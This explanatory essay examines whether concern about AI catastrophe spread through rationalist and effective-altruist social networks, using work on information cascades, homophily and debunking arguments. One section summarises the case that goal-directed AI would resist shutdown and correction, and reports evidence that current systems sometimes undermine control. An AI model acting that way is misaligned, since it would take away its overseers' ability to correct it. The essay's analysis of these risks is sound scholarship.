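# Skeptics' accounts of AI catastrophe concern as social contagion

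## The accusation and the communities it is aimed at

AI catastrophe concern is the belief that advanced AI has a non-negligible chance of killing humanity or permanently disempowering it. Much of the modern discussion began on mailing lists and blogs in the early 2000s. By 2023, hundreds of prominent AI scientists and other public figures had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics attribute that growth to social contagion. They say the belief spread through contact with people who already held it, in a small community with overlapping friendships, employers and grants, and that few believers assessed the risk for themselves.

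The wording of the accusation varies widely. Kleske (2026), in *Rationalists*, traces OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI companies, to one internet subculture that mixes probability theory with "apocalyptic prophecy". *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published by eNCA, quotes the New York Post's "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller's "The AI Doomsday Cartel". These labels don't settle whether the belief in AI catastrophe is true, since people also pick up true beliefs from their friends.

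### The argument for concern

Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi set out the argument for concern about AI catastrophe in 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, published in July 2025. Companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most cognitive work, and such systems will be most valuable if they can pursue long-term goals through complex plans. Nobody yet knows how to set those goals reliably. Developers shape a system by training it, so it can learn a goal that is close to the intended one but not the same. Whatever its goal, avoiding shutdown and acquiring money and computing power will help the system achieve it. A sufficiently capable system with an unintended goal therefore has a reason to stop its developers from correcting it. If it succeeds, people lose control and may never get it back.

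In a small experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed expert assessment, includes this example. It treats alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) as an open scientific problem and the likelihood of losing control as uncertain. Later that year, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) pointed to evidence that current systems already use limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rated the plausibility of loss-of-control scenarios as weak, but still backed continued monitoring. This evidence matters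 to an account of how concern about AI catastrophe spread, because people who hold that concern may have weighed it.

### Rationalists, effective altruists and their donors

Two movements appear in nearly every version of the accusation. The first is the rationalist community, which formed around blogs. The encyclopedia article *Rationalist community* dates Overcoming Bias to 2006, LessWrong to 2009, Slate Star Codex to 2013 and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, to 2021. Members try to rid their thinking of cognitive biases and highly value Bayesian inference, the rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. The community is strongest in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many members share houses.

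The community's central figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 and later created LessWrong. MIRI works on preventing AI catastrophe, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking, grew out of it. The order of events somewhat supports the critics. Yudkowsky had already been warning for years that hostile AI could destroy humanity when he wrote the essays that taught LessWrong's readers how to reason, between 2006 and 2009. Readers who came for the lessons in reasoning therefore found his conclusion about AI there too. However, a quarter of the 1,636 LessWrong readers surveyed in 2013 had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction rather than through friends.

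Effective altruism (EA) began at Oxford with the question of how to do the most good with a given sum of money. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can (Forlini, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026), whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, followed in 2011. That October, MacAskill was still emailing its team about what to call people like themselves (RealClearBooks, *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, 2023). The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement and runs its EA Global conferences, dates from 2012. AI came to the top of the agenda later, at least in careers advice, where 80,000 Hours has ranked it the world's most pressing problem since 2016.

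According to the journalist Kelsey Piper, effective altruists in the Bay Area and at Oxford heard about a possible AI apocalypse from rationalists they knew socially, who tried to persuade them that "getting AI right is a major priority for charitable giving". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the press covers technology, quotes this in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* as a sign of how entangled the two groups are. Piper's account does show that, but it also describes rationalists making a case to effective altruists.

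Rationalists and effective altruists overlap heavily but not completely. David Morris, a newsletter writer whom Weiss-Blatt cites, says a Venn diagram of the two groups would be close to a single circle. But the Bloomberg reporter Ellen Huet noted in 2023 that some rationalists don't consider themselves effective altruists, and vice versa. Effective altruism also covers causes other than AI. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that AI safety gets the most emphasis at present, but that global health and development has for many years received much more money.

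Weiss-Blatt names three donors behind the money that did go to AI: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 and who was later convicted of fraud. Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Its partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and, according to GiveWell (2017), became independent in June 2017. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and its announcement took credit for having "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015 on (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Critics and supporters can therefore agree that the main donor openly claims to have built up the field, and still disagree about whether it manufactured the belief in AI catastrophe.

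The frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, have ties to these communities. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in November 2024 that the site's ideas had "clearly" and heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. His position gives him reason to rate the site's influence highly, but he gave specifics. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was an early LessWrong poster who credits Yudkowsky with his decision to work on general AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, attended a CFAR workshop in 2015. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) mentions the grant alongside Anthropic's connections to the movement. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its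 president, Daniela Amodei. Neither she nor her brother Dario, the chief executive, has identified as an effective altruist.

### Four claims in one phrase

Ties like these are easy to document, but what they prove depends on which of at least four claims the accuser means by "contagion".

The most damaging version of the accusation is that people copied the belief from those around them without weighing the reasons. If so, an outsider can learn very little from the number of believers, because later believers added nothing to the thinking of the first few.

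But believers can also end up in the same group without having persuaded one another. Similar people seek each other out, a tendency sociologists call homophily, and these movements are rather uniform. A 2024 survey that Forlini cites found that effective altruists were 68.8% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32.4. Piper attributes their overlap with rationalists to a shared fondness for thought experiments with big real-world consequences, which both groups "then proceed to take very seriously". People with that taste might well have found the argument about AI convincing wherever they came across it. They would also have enjoyed each other's company, so the belief would be concentrated among friends just as it would if it had spread from person to person.

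Funding can also make concern look contagious by selecting who speaks. Suppose ten researchers study AI risk, five of them worried and five not, and a foundation funds only the worried ones. A few years later those five have salaries, institutes and invitations to testify, while the others have moved on to other subjects. The public hears near-unanimity, even though none of the researchers adopted their view from another. This would be a good reason to distrust a headcount of experts, but not to think that any of the five lacks reasons for their belief.

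People also commonly meet an argument through friends, think about it and find it good. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP interviewed at an EA Global conference in New York in October 2026, said that the movement's turn to AI had at first been "a little bit off-putting" to him, and that he had been "totally wrong about it". His early resistance suggests that he did not simply adopt the views of the people around him. But his quoted remarks do not include what changed his mind, and someone whose friends had gradually worn him down might say the same thing.

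Critics have also undergone conversions. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) recalls a colleague at a Cambridge research centre saying in 2019 that "Effective Altruism is the devil". Torres, a philosopher, strongly disagreed, but was "basically on board" within a few months. Contact came before belief here too, but it would be unfair to conclude from the sequence alone that Torres copied the colleague.

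Only the first of these claims, that people took up the belief without weighing it, describes copying. All four can be true at once, of different people or in part of the same person, and a record of who knew whom or who paid whom is consistent with each of them. To separate copying from persuasion, a critic has to show how people respond to reasons, which Weiss-Blatt does not do. Most of her evidence concerns donors, organisations and the boasts of insiders. She then charges that the validity of the community's claims hardly matters and "it's upholding the collective storyline that counts", which is an accusation of copying that a list of funders cannot support by itself.

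### The critics and what they want

Scholars and campaigners in AI ethics mostly want attention and regulation to focus on the harms of systems already in use. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group rationalism and EA with five other philosophies under the acronym TESCREAL, and Torres calls EA a dangerous cult. Müller and Spielkamp are more measured in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, and say they take long-term risks seriously. They object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people, because no violation of anyone's rights today can then compete. They would put the effort into assessing how AI affects fundamental rights and holding companies accountable for what they deploy. This criticism concerns how people weigh the risk, so it would apply even if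 no one had picked up the belief from others.

Investors and officials, by contrast, want less regulation and faster development. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and an adviser to President Trump, argues that organisations with links to EA form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose rules would handicap the United States against its competitors. Trump told the head of the chipmaker Nvidia in September 2026 that "the whole thing is a hoax". Sacks has a professional interest in AI, but that doesn't make him wrong, any more than a grant from Moskovitz makes a safety researcher wrong.

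Among journalists and commentators, Weiss-Blatt makes the most specific request. She wants reporters to say who is issuing a warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds the work, but she says she is not asking them to denounce every claim. Writers on the left focus more on wealth. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified their riches, while Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) objects that the money increasingly goes to other effective altruists.

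Scholars of religion compare these communities to faiths and sects. Greg Epstein pointed to the billions of dollars at stake and the lives that one group's "eccentric vision" might transform, and asked how much more "cult-y" it would have to be to count as a cult. He said he worried about power at least as much as belief.

Insiders with doubts have seen the social life up close, and they tend to want back something they think the movements lost. Post-rationalists, former members of the rationalist community who found it "a little culty" and dogmatic, complain that it neglected the parts of a good life that are hard to measure. strangecosmos discovered Giving What We Can in the late 2000s, when the point was to help the world's poorest people, and writes in *The sad decline of effective altruism* that the movement has since become entangled with cults and wasted years on dead-end ideas.

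These critics share a target but agree on little else, least of all AI. Sacks thinks the movement is holding the technology back, while Torres calls Anthropic, which builds some of the most powerful AI systems, "basically an EA organization". Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, thinks Trump has picked the wrong complaint and that the movement's excesses go well beyond doomerism. The critics also disagree about the movement's political alignment. Müller and Spielkamp write that EA and longtermism, the view that the far future should dominate present decisions, fit well with the political activity of Silicon Valley's allies, "especially from the current US administration". But Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official in that administration, calls EA's ideology "dangerous".

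## How copying can be told apart from shared reasoning

A record of friendships and grants can't show by itself that people copied their concern about AI catastrophe. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have studied how copying differs from persuasion and how much weight an outsider should give to the number of people who hold a belief, though mostly for beliefs unrelated to AI. Their results show what evidence of copying would look like.

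### How sensible people lock onto a wrong answer

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how a group can go wrong even when everyone in it reasons well. In an information cascade, people rationally ignore their own evidence because of what earlier people chose. In the simplest version of the model, people in a queue decide one at a time whether to adopt some practice. Before anyone sees evidence, adopting is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which points the right way with probability p, and sees what everyone ahead chose, but not why. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced flips a coin.

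Suppose that adopting is right and that each person's evidence points to the right choice with probability p = 0.7. The first person has only their own evidence, so they adopt with probability 0.7. The second person can infer the first person's evidence from that choice. If their own evidence agrees with it, they choose the same way. If it conflicts, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and they flip a coin. The chance that both adopt is therefore 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595, and the chance that both reject is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases, they choose differently.

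If the first two people both adopt, the third will adopt too, even if their own evidence favors rejecting, because adopting still has about a 57% chance of being right. The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted either way, so they learn nothing from that choice and face the same calculation, as does everyone after them. If the first two make different choices, those choices cancel out, and the third person has only their own evidence to go on, as the first did.

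Cascades start quickly. The chance that none has begun after ten people is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 2,500. The chance that the group ends up in a cascade on the wrong answer is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%.

If 101 people with evidence of the same quality decide in private and then vote, the majority is wrong about 13 times in a million. A queue of 101 people has just as much evidence, but their choices reveal almost none of it. An outsider who sees a hundred people adopt in a row can be only about 75% confident that they are right, compared with the 70% that the first person's evidence alone would have justified.

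Nobody in the queue is stupid, lazy or eager to fit in. The number of people who worry about AI could therefore be worthless as evidence even if those people are intelligent and none of them behaved foolishly.

The result depends on people seeing each other's choices but not each other's evidence. When they can see the evidence, each new piece adds to what the group knows, even if the person who has it goes along with the crowd, and enough contrary evidence changes the group's mind. The rationalist community publishes its reasons at great length, so the result applies poorly to its regular readers. It applies much better to a newspaper reader who learns that hundreds of scientists have signed a short statement about extinction.

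Cascades are also fragile. At p = 0.7, suppose a thousand people have adopted and then one contrary piece of evidence, no better than any single person's, becomes public. The next person in the queue follows their own evidence again, which ends the cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity enforced by punishing deviants, which withstands small shocks. A belief that survives years of contrary public evidence is therefore unlikely to be a pure cascade. Its holders either have better reasons than the people in the queue or are under social pressure to keep believing.

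### How many opinions a crowd is worth

Most real groups fall somewhere between the queue and the secret ballot. Their members do some thinking of their own and also share sources, teachers and friends. For estimates that people average together, statisticians have a simple formula for what such a group is worth:

effective number of independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of people and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two people's errors. If errors are independent, averaging n estimates divides the variance of the error by n, because one person's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate. Errors that people share don't cancel. With correlation ρ, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of a single estimate. The formula is the reciprocal of this fraction.

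For 100 people whose errors correlate at 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so they count for about three independent people. The effective number can never rise above 1/ρ, so even a million such people would count for about three. At a correlation of 0.05, 100 people count for about 17.

Reliable people agree simply by being right, so ρ can't be inferred from how uniform a group's opinions are. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), points out that two people who each answer correctly five times in six must reach the same conclusion at least two-thirds of the time. Measuring the correlation between errors requires questions with known answers, and nobody can yet score forecasts of AI catastrophe that way. The 0.3 above is an illustration. Anyone who says that the thousands of people worried about AI amount to a handful of independent opinions needs to justify some such number.

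Errors can be correlated even among people who have never met. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies' choice of which drugs to test could explain part of that gap. Either way, a patient who counted ten favourable company-funded reports as ten separate opinions would be overcounting.

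### When a follower's agreement counts

Goldman asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count how many other experts take each side. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even if the guru has ten thousand followers, their agreement gives an outsider no evidence about whether the guru is right. As Alexandra (2014) puts Goldman's point, treating it as further support would mean counting the same evidence twice.

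He backs this up with some probability theory. Call the claim H, and suppose that one expert, X, believes it. How strongly X's belief supports H depends on a ratio: the chance that X would believe H if it were true, divided by the chance that X would believe it if it were false. When a second expert, Y, agrees, the outsider multiplies that ratio by another one:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

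A blind follower agrees with X whether H is true or false, so both chances are 1, their ratio is 1, and the agreement adds no evidence for H. The same holds for a follower who agrees 80% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether H is true. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

Suppose X believes 70% of true claims of this kind and 30% of false ones, and the outsider starts at even odds. Learning that X believes a claim raises the outsider's confidence in it to 70%. If Y is a non-discriminating reflector, equally likely to agree with X whether the claim is true or false, Y's agreement leaves that confidence at 70%. If Y instead agrees with 80% of X's true beliefs and only 40% of X's false ones, Y's agreement raises it to about 82%.

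Goldman describes two ways Y could earn that extra weight. Y might reach the conclusion without relying on X, for instance by running a separate experiment. Or Y might hear X's reasons, think of objections that X never considered, and agree only after finding answers to them. The second way matters for the accusation against AI safety, because when someone heard the argument from a friend, their agreement can still add weight if they checked it.

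In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) argued that Goldman's principle isn't true in general, that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the guru example and others like it are unconvincing. He granted that the literature on cascades contains an important truth that Goldman was trying to express, but he ended with a qualified defence of judging a question by how many experts take each side.

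The philosopher Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013. Barnett reconstructs her argument with a logic exam in which a student who can't solve a problem peeks at three equally good classmates. Anna has one answer, and Beth has another, which Chad copied. Most people first think this leaves one opinion against one. Lackey replied that it depends on how Chad copied. He may have double-checked Beth's answer, which makes it more likely to be right than an unchecked one. He may have checked only that Beth is good at logic, which is also some evidence in her favour. If he did neither, his opinion is worthless because he was irrational, so on her view no special rule about dependent opinions is needed.

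Barnett accepts most of this but thinks the rule survives, and he offers an example. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by how it struts, while one woman, Dawn, judges by its head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn says a particular chicken is female and the millions say it is male. An onlooker who knows all this should think the two answers equally likely, even though everyone involved is rational and the millions may never have met. The millions count as one opinion because anyone could have predicted that they would agree.

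Barnett argues that an extra opinion adds nothing if an informed observer could have been certain beforehand that it would match one already counted. His example is an exam in which each student is right five times in six. Beth's answer alone justifies about 83% confidence. If Chad is certain to copy her, his agreement leaves confidence at 83%, but if he works independently and agrees, it rises to about 96%. If he copies but has an even chance of catching any mistake, and never changes a right answer, his agreement raises it to about 91%. A critical follower's agreement is therefore substantial evidence, though weaker than that of someone who worked independently.

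Suppose Chad defers to Beth because he has checked her record. If nobody knew beforehand what he would find, his decision to defer is evidence about her reliability. Once people know that he trusts her, each further answer he takes from her adds no evidence. Similarly, a careful person's decision to defer to Yudkowsky is some evidence about Yudkowsky's judgment, and much weaker evidence about AI.

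These philosophers disagree less than they seem to. They can all accept that someone who only repeats a claim adds nothing and that someone who checks it adds something. Barnett's account is the most useful for judging the cases against AI safety, because it gives an observer something to investigate. In his example, Beth comes up with an argument and Chad finds it convincing. Barnett asks how likely Chad was to be persuaded if the argument was good, and how likely if it was bad. If Beth is so charismatic that Chad would have agreed either way, his agreement is very little evidence that the argument is good.

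Those questions suit the effective altruists who, in Piper's account, first heard about AI from rationalist friends. Their acceptance of this cause would carry weight if they had turned down other unusual causes that equally clever friends pitched with equal energy, but almost none if they tended to take up whatever those friends brought them. The chicken example also raises a problem that doesn't depend on friendship. Thousands of people learned how to reason by reading the same LessWrong essays, and if those essays contain a mistake about how to handle speculative risks, their readers could all make it without ever talking to each other.

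Copying should be judged separately for each opinion a person holds. The same researcher might have worked through the argument that advanced AI could escape control, but simply adopted a colleague's estimate of when it will arrive.

### Why a map of friendships proves so little

Critics usually start with who knows whom, but this evidence is hard to interpret because of homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) illustrates this with two invented students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured. Their injuries also cause both to change weight. An observer who knows about the friendship and the weight changes, but not the injuries, will think one influenced the other.

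The effects of shared surroundings can also be mistaken for copying. Friends tend to live and work in the same places, where the same things happen to them. A group of programmers in San Francisco may all become worried in the same month because they tried the same new model at work. Their messages to each other that month would look just as if the worry had spread from one person to the next.

*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* says it is generally impossible to compare people who are alike in every way that matters, some with worried friends and some without, unless researchers control how the data are collected and have extremely rich information about each person. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved more generally that, without strong assumptions, observational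 data can't separate homophily, contagion and the effect of people's own traits. Their examples also show that a popular test for contagion, which relies on one-sided friendships, can't identify a causal effect. If Ann names Bob as a friend but Bob doesn't name Ann, the test assumes that influence runs from Bob to Ann and treats a lopsided correlation between them as a sign of contagion.

This result is a problem for defenders of the rationalists as well as for skeptics. Shalizi and Thomas also showed that simple imitation can produce a strong correlation between people's lasting traits and their choices, even when the two have no natural connection. If mathematicians mostly befriend mathematicians and pick up opinions from them at random, some opinions will end up seeming typical of mathematicians. So a correlation between being analytical and worrying about AI wouldn't show that analytical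 people are drawn to the argument and would have believed it anyway, as a defender might say.

Good data can help separate influence from homophily. In *Distinguishing Influence-Based Contagion from Homophily-Driven Diffusion in Dynamic Networks*, Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) tracked the daily spread of a mobile app among 27.4 million users of an instant-messaging service. They matched people whose friends had adopted the app with very similar people whose friends had not. Homophily accounted for more than half of the apparent contagion, and earlier methods had overstated the influence of friends by 300 to 700%, but some influence remained. A comparable study of AI catastrophe concern would have to match people on traits that hardly anyone records, such as a taste for strange thought experiments.

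Random exposure would avoid this problem. If a reading course on AI risk had 400 suitable applicants for 200 places and the organisers chose by lottery, the winners and losers would be alike on average, including in ways nobody measured. If the winners were more worried than the losers a year later, the course would have caused the difference.

Even that would not show copying, because a course provides both arguments and new friends. The organisers would need a second lottery among the winners. Half would study the strongest version of the argument and half a version with a serious flaw, in equally friendly groups with equally admired teachers. If the flawed version convinced just as many people, the participants would be Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors. If it convinced far fewer, they would be responding to the reasons, even if they also enjoyed the company.

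### What a bad origin does to a belief

Many critics would say they don't need an experiment. They argue that someone who would never have worried about AI without moving to Berkeley isn't justified in being confident in that worry. This is a debunking argument, in which critics claim that a belief is unsupported because its cause has no connection with whether it is true.

A debunker has to find a cause of the belief that isn't also a good reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with someone who believes that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen. The memory causes the belief but is also a good reason for it, so pointing to the memory doesn't debunk the belief.

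The best-known example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that people who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between sentences true by meaning alone and sentences true because of how the world is, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though they knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction and was disturbed to think that he did so because he had gone to Oxford.

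In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) works out when this sort of discovery should change someone's mind. She describes an experiment in which volunteers watch a short video, read some data about pet therapy for elderly patients and become convinced that it works. They then learn by email that for half of them, chosen without their knowledge, the video contained hidden cues that made them misread the data. A volunteer can't reply that pet therapy obviously works and that she was lucky to see the data clearly, because the cues would have made it seem obvious. There is a 50% chance that the cues affected her, so she should be less confident.

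Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or the arguments that led them to it. She rejects a stricter rule, on which people must drop any belief unless they can independently prove themselves reliable, because they would have to give up almost all their beliefs.

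On this rule, learning that Berkeley caused the belief does little by itself to discredit it. Most physicists would not believe in quarks if they had never entered a physics department, but that gives them no reason to doubt quarks, because physics departments are good places to learn about matter. The debunker has to give a reason to think that the Bay Area makes people worse at judging AI. Evidence that newcomers lose friends or job offers if they voice doubts would count, though evidence that they find weak arguments as convincing as strong ones would be better.

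Cohen himself thought that Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy, yet they produced opposite views. One of them had to be leading its students astray, and he had no independent reason to think it wasn't his. A rationalist or a university computer scientist is in the same position if they consider both groups equally good judges of AI and find that people's opinions mostly depend on which group they fell in with. That discovery should make both less confident, and it doesn't favour the sceptic.

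White and Vavova disagree about why such cases are troubling. According to Vavova, White thinks Cohen should be troubled only because other able people reject his view, and that where he studied adds nothing to this worry. She answers that brainwashing would cast doubt on a belief even if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, leaving nobody to disagree. Her answer seems right, and it implies that a community could be unanimous and still have reason to doubt its beliefs. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, adds "gray cases", in which it makes sense for people to worry about what shaped a belief even though they haven't been given enough reason to abandon it. Many people on both sides of the argument about AI are probably in this position.

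Even if a critic showed that nearly everyone who worries about AI had copied the belief, the arguments for it would be as good or as bad as before, although the number of believers would be very weak evidence. Someone outside the social circles where the belief spread could still check the argument that systems with long-term goals would resist shutdown. Similarly, the volunteers in Vavova's experiment can't trust their own reading of the data, but a colleague who never saw the video can read the same pages and find that pet therapy works.

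Even if the critic showed that people had copied the belief, that would not show that the belief is false. Inferring that a belief is false from its origin is the genetic fallacy. If a drunk starts a rumour that a bridge is unsafe, and everyone in the village believes it only because of the rumour, their belief has no support, but the bridge may still be about to fall down.

### Signs to look for

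No single observation can settle whether a group copied its belief, but several kinds of evidence bear on it.

- **Timing.** If people copied, their views should change soon after they join a group, move city or take a job. If they responded to evidence, changes should cluster around new results and appear at about the same time in circles that have little to do with each other. Friends also pass on new results, so dates alone seldom decide the matter.
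- **Reasons.** People who have weighed an argument can usually state it, say which step is weakest and deal with an objection they haven't met before. Goldman warns against being impressed by speed and polish, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also have. He gives more weight to whether one side keeps answering the other's points and gets no answer to its own.
- **Response to new evidence.** Confidence should sometimes go down as well as up, and the parts of the view that the evidence bears on should move most. A belief that collapses at one piece of bad news looks like a cascade. A belief that nothing can move looks like loyalty.
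- **Shared errors.** A teacher suspects copying when two exam papers contain the same odd mistake, because there are many ways to be wrong. Dated forecasts are useful for this. Goldman's example is an eclipse predicted for 2130, which only specialists can work out now and anyone in the right town will be able to see on the day. Forecasts of what AI will do by a given year become checkable in the same way, though people can also miss together because the available evidence misled them all.
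- **Belief after leaving.** If friendship, status or salary keeps the belief going, it should fade in people who give those up. Someone who has quarrelled with the community, lost the job and still expects AI catastrophe isn't believing it for the company, though they may have copied it in the first place.
- **Arrival without contact.** People who reached the view before the networks existed, or far away from them, add the most. They add less if they relied on the same argument as everyone else, as the chicken example shows.

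The same tests apply to people who dismiss the risk. An engineer may regard AI catastrophe as science fiction because everyone at her company does. A hundred skeptics whose errors correlate at 0.3 also provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones.

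## The comparison with apocalyptic religion

Some skeptics say that concern about AI catastrophe spreads by conversion, as end-times religion does. The comparison goes back at least to 1998, when David Noble, in *The Religion of Technology*, looked for the religious roots of artificial intelligence and other fields. In the following decade, scholars who took up the comparison mostly applied it to people who looked forward to superhuman AI.

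### From robot heaven to AI doom

In *Apocalyptic AI*, an article later expanded into a 2010 book, the religion scholar Geraci (2008) compared popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. Both expressed alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation that humans would be changed so they could live there in purified bodies. Geraci's main examples were the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to escape death by moving their minds into machines. Mockers call this hope "the rapture of the geeks", a phrase that Grba (2025) repeats in *Insidious Imaginaries*. The optimists' hope closely resembles apocalyptic religion, but someone who thinks AI will kill everybody expects neither the new world nor the purified body.

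The sociologist James Hughes extended the comparison to fear in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), one of the founding volumes of research on such risks. Yudkowsky wrote two of its other chapters. Hughes also presented the argument in a talk, *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases* (2008), at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The field therefore heard the comparison early, and from a colleague. Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, introduces him as a director of the World Transhumanist Association, which promoted the use of technology to enhance human beings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-edited the volume, had co-founded that association.

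Hughes defines millennialism as the expectation that the present world will end and a perfect one will replace it. He thinks it encourages four errors: excessive optimism, excessive pessimism, fatalism, and the belief that one person, group or project has a unique part to play in saving everybody. But he warns that recognising one of these attitudes doesn't show that it's mistaken. He writes that apocalyptic anxiety during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was "entirely warranted".

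Hughes even thought that apocalyptic fear could be useful. In the late 1990s, the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing old software that stored years as two digits. Some people expected society to collapse and bought guns and food, but many analysts believe that the repairs prevented real failures. In work published twelve years before Covid-19, Hughes suggested that governments had perhaps felt too little apocalyptic anxiety to prepare properly for pandemics.

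### Cegłowski's reason not to listen

The software developer Maciej Cegłowski used the comparison as a reason to distrust good arguments. In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), published on Idle Words, he imagines strangers in robes who come to the door and convince the listener with good arguments that a UFO is on its way. Taking the "inside view" means weighing their arguments, while taking the "outside view" means noticing the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and concluding that they belong to a cult.

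In a 2016 talk, Cegłowski recommends taking the outside view of belief in AI risk, which he calls "Religion 2.0". In his account, the machine has God's powers, the end is near, the believers need money, and superintelligence offers them immortality in four ways. He describes many believers as "freakishly smart" and wonders whether this makes them both open to religious conversion and good at converting others. This is a contagion theory, and he tells his audience he wants to vaccinate them. Boing Boing was still sharing the talk in 2026, in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*

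The advice makes sense for anyone who tends to lose arguments to clever talkers. Cegłowski says he is such a person, and he takes the idea from Scott Alexander, the rationalist who wrote Slate Star Codex. But it is hard to decide whom the believers resemble. Cegłowski opens his talk with the Los Alamos physicists who asked whether the first atomic bomb test could set fire to the atmosphere. They too were extremely smart people in a remote compound who worried about ending the world. He trusts them because they understood nuclear reactions well enough to calculate the answer, which is an inside-view judgment.

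He did argue that AI was different in this respect, calling AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", enjoyable to think about but impossible to test by experiment with the technology of 2016. That objection was fair then, but it has weakened because researchers can now test parts of the argument on real systems, as they did with the agent that ran to where the coin used to be.

### Andreessen's borrowed definition

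Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, says in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that every important new technology has set off a moral panic, which he defines as "a social contagion". He divides those who call for AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who stand to profit from the rules. He also says that AI risk has become a cult.

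To support the comparison, Andreessen took an encyclopedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming upheaval that will transform society, and inserted AI into it in square brackets. The arrival of AI fits easily as the coming transformation, but other parts of the definition had to be adapted more. The purified world after the disaster became one with AI bans, and the believers' reward became, at the least, an acknowledgement that they had been right, which is a much weaker reward than eternal life.

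His better evidence is the record of false alarms about technologies from electric lighting to the internet, which he takes from a website called Pessimists Archive. But a collection of failed warnings can't show how often warnings fail. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where those people were in the archive.

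The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered Andreessen that same month in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. He agreed with a good deal of the essay, including its doubts about regulation. But he objected that Andreessen called the worriers cultists and questioned their motives instead of addressing their argument that people might fail to control advanced models. Andreessen's one answer was that AI is code and will no more come alive than a toaster will. But the argument for concern doesn't need the machine to be alive, since a chess program does what it takes to win without being alive.

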